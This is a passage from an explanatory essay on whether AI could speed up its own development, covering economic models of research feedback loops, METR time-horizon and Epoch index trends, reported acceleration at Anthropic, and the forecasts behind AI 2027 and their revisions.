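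The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to prices. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much computing power per researcher, and one with a σ of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of pay, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

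The estimate of σ depends on what counts as an input. If the input is computing power itself, σ is 2.58, which would mean researchers could easily replace computing power. But experiments may be useful only if they are nearly as large as the models a company is trying to improve. If the input is the number of experiments of that size a company could afford, σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments irreplaceable.

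Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the proportions are almost reversed. The estimate of 2.58 has a different weakness. If computing power itself were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ fell to around zero.

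The underlying disagreement is over how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that better algorithms also make the leading models more powerful, so the number of experiments at the leading scale stays the same. A laboratory that can learn from experiments a thousandth of that size can run a thousand times as many, but this one-off gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments.

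### Research tasks that only people can do

Jones's weak links apply to AI research too, because the tasks that only people can do would limit its speed. But the share of those tasks may shrink. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology reduces that share and also lets each chip do more research.

To see why the second effect matters, take the extreme case in which the human share alone sets the pace of research. If each doubling of technology halves that share, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speed rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times the original, and growth accelerates whenever r is above 1, as if there were no bottleneck. If each doubling cuts the share by only 29%, growth accelerates only if r is above 2. If the share stops falling at some minimum, growth eventually stops accelerating, however high r is.

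The weak-links argument therefore holds only if humans continue to do at least one research task for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste", the judgement of which problems and ideas are worth pursuing, as a possible example. Even if AI takes over every such task, the shortage of chips remains, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out.

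### Adding chips and the wider economy

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to find out what software could do alone. In practice, better AI would earn money to buy more chips and could help design them. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model these wider feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

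Their condition covers any number of technologies that help to improve one another. For each pair, one asks by what percentage a 1% improvement in one technology speeds up progress in the other, and puts the answers in a square table, M. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, progress accelerates without outside help when

ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M), the largest eigenvalue of the table, measures the combined strength of all the loops. These invented figures for software and hardware show how it works:

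| | 1% better software | 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up software progress by | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Speeds up hardware progress by | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The two technologies accelerate together because ρ(M) is about 1.02, although neither would alone, since 0.9 and 0.5 are both below 1. With only two technologies, one can check this by confirming that the product of their effects on each other, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

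When software is close to the threshold, weak links to other sectors are enough to push the whole system over it. In one run of the model, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. This result depends heavily on the returns to software research. If the 0.9 in the example were 0.8, the shortfalls would multiply to 0.10 and growth would not accelerate. The date of the singularity also depends on how fast software is improving at the start, because a loop that barely passes the threshold takes a long time to speed up. The model's results are therefore still subject to the uncertainty about r in software, even though the model doesn't rely on software alone.

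Explosive growth in the whole economy faces objections beyond those about the research loop. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was also unwarranted. Local opposition to building data centres has since become a practical obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

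### How strong the loop is now

The models above mostly describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists instead estimate how strong the loop already is. They ask whether AI progress has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of people, the computing power and all other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

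return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

As before, r is the return to research, but here research effort includes computing power as well as people. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of chips have each grown at about the same rate, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1.

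Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Models gain about 4.5 points each time the computing power used to train them doubles. The researchers assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms brings the same gain. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

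No one has measured that figure directly, so the estimate is rough. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Equivalently, doubling software efficiency now raises research effort by about 50%, but would have to raise it by 100% to reach the threshold.

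Cunningham and colleagues consider the 9% too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and labour is only part of what research requires. But the 9% is an average, and the effect per point could have changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points brought 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and also came from the last eight points, each brought 9%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect per point is rising.

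The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several of the estimates they cite, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Extra research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
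| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, which covers every kind of algorithmic improvement, would put the threshold below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold if algorithms are improving at the same rate. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

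The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but weakly supported. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise says that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

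The calibration also leaves out money, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In their wider model, the strengths of the research and economic loops must sum to more than 1. The research loop currently contributes about 0.6. By the same arithmetic, spending on training could supply the remaining 0.4 if each extra point of capability raised an AI company's budget by about 6%. Revenue at these companies has roughly tripled each year, so an increase of that size is conceivable. But investors provide most of the companies' money, and revenue can grow for reasons other than better models. One company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but a whole industry may not be able to.

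This loop still looks very weak in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Why an acceleration might stop early

Passing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion, because the strength of each link can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of its own development than with others, which could produce short "growth spurts". The parts that AI cannot improve would then become weak links. Other parts may be close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

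AI may also do the easiest work first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many people who work with such agents think the agents have so far found only the easiest improvements. If so, a burst of early improvements would be poor evidence of how fast later ones will come.

Hardware could limit the loop even if AI never ran out of ideas. The calibration treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect on capability. But there is evidence that algorithms have improved more at large scales than at small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe,

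capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. If both start at 10, capability is 100, and doubling A alone changes nothing. If T then doubles as well, capability rises to 400. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would pile up better algorithms that it could not yet use.

An acceleration could also be limited to AI research. The loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, which are easier to train because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress in software, mathematics and computational chemistry might then follow a hockey stick while messier work, and most of the economy, continued to improve incrementally. They add that a narrow system might still discover a learning method that works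 in every field, such as one that needs far less data, and the gains could then spread quickly beyond the narrow areas.

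## What AI progress has looked like from 2019 to 2026

If AI is already speeding up its own development, the rate of AI progress should still be rising. A one-off improvement in training methods would instead raise the rate once, either permanently or temporarily. The public records mostly fit a single increase in the rate in about 2024. Internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggest a second increase since October 2025, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

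Most AI tests are of little help here because they give a percentage score, which has to level off at 100%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later, so their scores can no longer show how fast AI is improving.

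### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed METR's measure, which rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete and has no fixed maximum. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They estimated that the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024.

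METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 4 hours.

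A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software and have clear goals that a computer can check, so a model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's human testers also lack the background knowledge an employee would have, so they take longer than an employee would.

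### One break, continuous acceleration or a temporary burst

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It barely changed the long-run trend but made recent progress look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
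| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The apparent continuous acceleration in the table could come from a single change in growth rate, because the periods overlap. Suppose a horizon doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 100 days after that. Trend lines through evenly spaced measurements up to the end of 2025 would give doubling times of 167 days since 2019, 115 days since 2023 and 100 days since 2024.

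A temporary effect would also fit the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company can multiply the share of its computing power used for such training only while that share is small. If the 196-day trend had continued through 2024 and 2025, a one-off 23-fold gain over the same period would also have produced a doubling time of 89 days. Growth would return to the old rate once that gain ended.

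METR's figures for individual models offer a rough way to choose between these explanations.

| From | To | Horizon, in minutes | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.5 to 3.6 | almost no growth |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3.6 to 5 | about 400 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 to 60 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 60 to 320 | 113 |

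Growth was slightly slower in the last period than in the one before, so the speed-up looks more like a break in the trend or a temporary burst than continuous acceleration. But the margins of error are wide. The time horizon of Opus 4.5 could be from 170 to 729 minutes, and that range alone would allow a doubling time in the last period of 76 to 182 days.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

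That could reverse the order of the last two rows. If gains below 30 minutes count for almost nothing, the rise from 5 to 60 minutes is little more than one real doubling, while the rise from 60 to 320 minutes is 2.4 doublings in about the same time. AI would then have improved faster in 2025 than in 2024, and continuous acceleration would be plausible again.

METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is some evidence against runaway growth up to that date, but METR did not include later models or test an exponential whose rate changes once.

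Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people seem to have little effect on the doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, even though one plausible error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error wouldn't change the doubling times because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

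An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average tester's. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than the table shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### What the sixteen-hour limit hides

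To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR measured the human times for just five of them; the rest are estimates. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

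METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is right, the horizon at least tripled in the 165 days between that model's release and the May update. That implies a doubling time of at most 104 days, so the fast growth apparently lasted into the spring of 2026.

After that, the old tasks can't be used to tell the possible trends apart. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon a year later would be about 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days, and 93 hours with 89 days. All three are above the limit, so a return to the old rate and a continued boom would look the same on this suite in the year when the difference matters most.

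In November 2026 METR published new evaluations of public models in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This continued improvement is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't show that growth is speeding up further.

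The models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's long exponential trend comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving at choosing what to research.

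### Epoch's index and its arbitrary scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the clearest case of a single step, since its rate of growth nearly doubled once and has stayed roughly the same since. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

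The index fits METR's record well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of AI forecasts, Ramez Naam reports that about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points a year, every four months. METR's original estimate was seven months, and more recent estimates are close to four. The match only partly confirms the index, because both series cover many of the same models and the conversion comes from comparing them.

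The conversion also shows why a straight line on the index need not mean constant progress. A steady gain of 15 points a year corresponds to an eightfold increase every year in the length of task that AI can complete. Both descriptions are incremental, but a forecaster who looks only at the points could think that very little is happening.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving steadily, or that one model was a bigger advance than another. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

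This objection defeats claims about how fast capability "really" grows, but not narrower claims about how quickly the length of completed tasks doubles or how much faster research goes. If each point on Epoch's index adds more to research productivity than it used to, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, research would accelerate even if the index rose by a steady 15 points a year.

### Acceleration inside Anthropic

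A self-improving system should show its effects first inside the companies that build it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

Claude's share of the research rose 26-fold in six months, to 26%. It can't keep growing at that rate, because less than two more doublings would take it to 100%. The share is also a poor measure of how much faster research has become. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The total gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

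Anthropic will take stronger precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, a threshold it has set for itself. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

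At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It published its main findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

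So the claim that progress has not doubled is now out of date, or at least in serious doubt. METR's staff don't seem to have set out to find this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

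The finding depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi, who finds the acceleration obvious, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth.

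That would explain how Anthropic could speed up while Epoch's index of the best public models rose steadily. Another explanation, from Naam, is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than leading and stops once a company is in front. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

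### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with much uncertainty. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers are accurate for the tasks people had in mind, the overall gain could be much smaller. If people did half of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the same speed,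 they would finish all of it less than twice as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar points about computing costs and criticised the lack of evidence in the public report.

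These objections don't contradict METR directly, because a company can spend more on experiments, staff and running AI agents without its training compute growing any faster. METR saw data on many of these inputs, but readers can't use it to settle the dispute because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything confidential, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes would help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

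No independent series therefore tracks AI's contribution to its own progress. METR's review is independent, but it covers one company's data at one time. It also can't show the shape of the acceleration. A ratio of 1.9 between two periods could come from a step in October 2025, a rate that is still climbing, or a year of catching up. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. The evidence that one has begun is now considerably better, at least for Anthropic, but a single year of data isn't enough to show that it will continue.

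### Slower progress on real research tasks

Naam thinks that tests like METR's give a misleading picture of AI progress, and he relies on figures from AI companies' everyday work. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates on real internal tasks of different lengths for January to July. It extended the data in November. Google DeepMind released similar figures for a single period.

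From these, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Based on Epoch's index, one would expect tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Some of this gap comes from differences in how well people know the project. An expert who knows it well may need only a tenth of the time METR's testers do, so a one-hour task in METR's suite might take six minutes at OpenAI. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave Naam's gap at three or four times, probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

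The growth rate matters more than the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew equally fast, the real one would be only some months or years behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. This is the best evidence that progress on tests has not fully carried over into research.

Naam's data, however, cover only four months at one company. The tasks researchers give to AI also change as it improves, whereas METR's tasks stay the same. If researchers hand over harder and vaguer work as soon as easier work succeeds, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the AI gets better. Naam's data make it unsafe to assume that METR's doubling time matches the pace of real research, but they don't show that AI progress has slowed.

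### How long an unexplained trend should last

People who expect incremental progress often respond to charts like METR's by saying that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. Scott Alexander answered this argument in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He accepts that AI progress must level off at some point, but objects to assuming that this point is the present.

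Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data to forecast the likely path of AI capabilities. The next model released did not match the forecast. METR avoids S-curves because its data show no slowdown yet. Without a slowdown, the ceiling is as hard to estimate as it was in Modis's forecast of internet use.

The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form,

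probability of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)

where T is the age of the trend. Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes T seven years. The trend then has a 78% chance of lasting two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending sooner. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years. He calls seven years the average, but it is really the median, because under this formula the average is infinite.

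The estimate depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander says T should be the time since the trend last changed shape, and both METR's and Epoch's series seem to have changed shape in 2024. The current, faster trend is therefore only about two years old in May 2026, so its chance of ending within two more years is about 50% rather than 22%.

Lindy's Law also can't be used to predict what happens after a trend ends. A trend can end because growth slows or because it speeds up, so the rule gives no reason to expect an S-curve rather than a hockey stick.

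## How the choice of model changes AI forecasts

An AI forecast depends on the curve the forecaster assumes and the years of data used to fit it. Suppose the best AI models had a 16-hour time horizon in April 2026, roughly METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, would then be about seven doublings away.

| Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours | Date | Horizon in December 2027 | Horizon in December 2028 |
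|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 49 | May 2030 | 116 hours | 380 hours |
| 4 months, constant | 28 | August 2028 | 510 hours | 4,100 hours |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 21 | January 2028 | 1,500 hours | 630,000 hours |
| 89 days, constant | 20 | December 2027 | 1,800 hours | 31,500 hours |

Bending the four-month curve upward brings the forecast date forward by seven months. Changing the years used to fit a steady trend moves the date by 29 months, because METR found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. The earliest date in the table comes from an incremental forecast, so an early date alone doesn't show that a forecaster expects a hockey stick.

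The choice of curve matters more in longer-range forecasts. In December 2027 the two fastest paths are almost the same. A year later the accelerating path is at 630,000 hours, which is more than 300 working years and twenty times the other. It reaches infinity in August 2029 because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first.

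Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He thinks forecasters have neglected the generation time, which is the time each trip round the feedback loop takes. Suppose the generation time prevents any doubling from taking less than two months. The first seven doublings on the accelerating path all take longer than that, so the forecast date for reaching a 2,000-hour horizon doesn't change. After that, growth becomes a steady exponential, and the forecast horizon for December 2028 is about 97,000 hours instead of 630,000.

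### The two accelerations in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, the best-known hockey-stick forecast, in April 2025. In the scenario, as co-author Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially.

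The forecast behind the scenario gave considerable weight to the time horizon itself accelerating, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. The reasoning is that each further doubling may require fewer new skills. Someone who can fill an hour usefully may be unable to plan a day, but someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one. If AI can eventually do any task that people can, whatever its length, the horizon becomes infinite at some date. All of this could happen even if people did all the research, so shrinking doubling times alone are not evidence of self-improvement.

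The other acceleration comes from AI doing research. At the scenario's fictional company, the first agent doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and the second triples it. If algorithms supply half of all AI progress and extra computing power supplies the other half, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress only doubles the overall pace.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) objected to the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) takes 10% less time than the last, because it largely determines the forecast in advance. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or 16 hours. AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now acknowledges that people disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will change and that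 this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

In *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*, tailwindthinking raises a different objection, this time to the research speed-up. The post grants that AI writes code and summarises research well, but argues that the scenario gives no adequate reason to expect AI to match the best researchers at checking whether results are sound, noticing unexplored assumptions or choosing between lines of research. Some of the post's evidence now looks weaker. It said OpenAI would already have released GPT-5 if it had a model that deserved the name, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The argument about judgement has held up better, since METR's staff found nothing useful among the AI evaluations that models designed in late 2026.

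The forecasters behind AI 2027 disagreed about timelines, and the year in the title was never the whole group's best guess. FutureSearch (2025), which co-authored the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for superhuman coders, while the team's model gave December 2028. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted a less likely story so that it could be detailed.

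### Why the group's dates moved

One milestone that AI Futures Project forecasts is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose between them for software work. Three months after the previous forecast, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

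The main changes were to the doubling time and the time horizon required for an automated coder, and neither made the curve bend more. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and they lowered this to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Over seven doublings, going from 5.5 months to 4 saves more than ten months. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

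In August 2026 the group added a method that doesn't use the time horizon at all. It starts from "uplift", the number of times faster AI makes software engineers, and in its simplest form it assumes that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is uplift today, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and D = 5, which give a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. He treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound for present uplift, and using it lengthens the wait to 44 months. Using the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey shortens it to 13 months. So forecasters who agree on a steady exponential, its doubling time and its target could still give any date from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, because nobody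 knows how much AI helps engineers now.

A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. AI Futures Project finds this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### Reality against the scenario

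The group also compares AI 2027 with actual events. It estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in April 2026, and at 70% to 90% in August. AI 2027 predicted that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months, which is close to the group's current estimate of seven. It also predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The group calls its forecast of how much the public would care about AI its biggest miss.

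These grades are less informative than they look. The authors graded their own predictions, and in August they dropped some older, previously graded ones about benchmarks and computing power. A larger problem is that both grades cover years in which the scenario has AI improving gradually, before the sharp acceleration begins in 2027, so a good incremental forecast would have scored well too.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the first substantial evidence about that later part. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's rounded figures, which are that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. On those figures, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario.

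All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best people without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

That is a large change to base on one report about one company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, AI would be making progress only about 8% faster, and the scenario would be well behind schedule. Lifland and colleagues also posted their update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

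thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been reporting. He also warns that small differences in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in dates. The table at the start of this section shows the same sensitivity.

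### A century of progress in a decade

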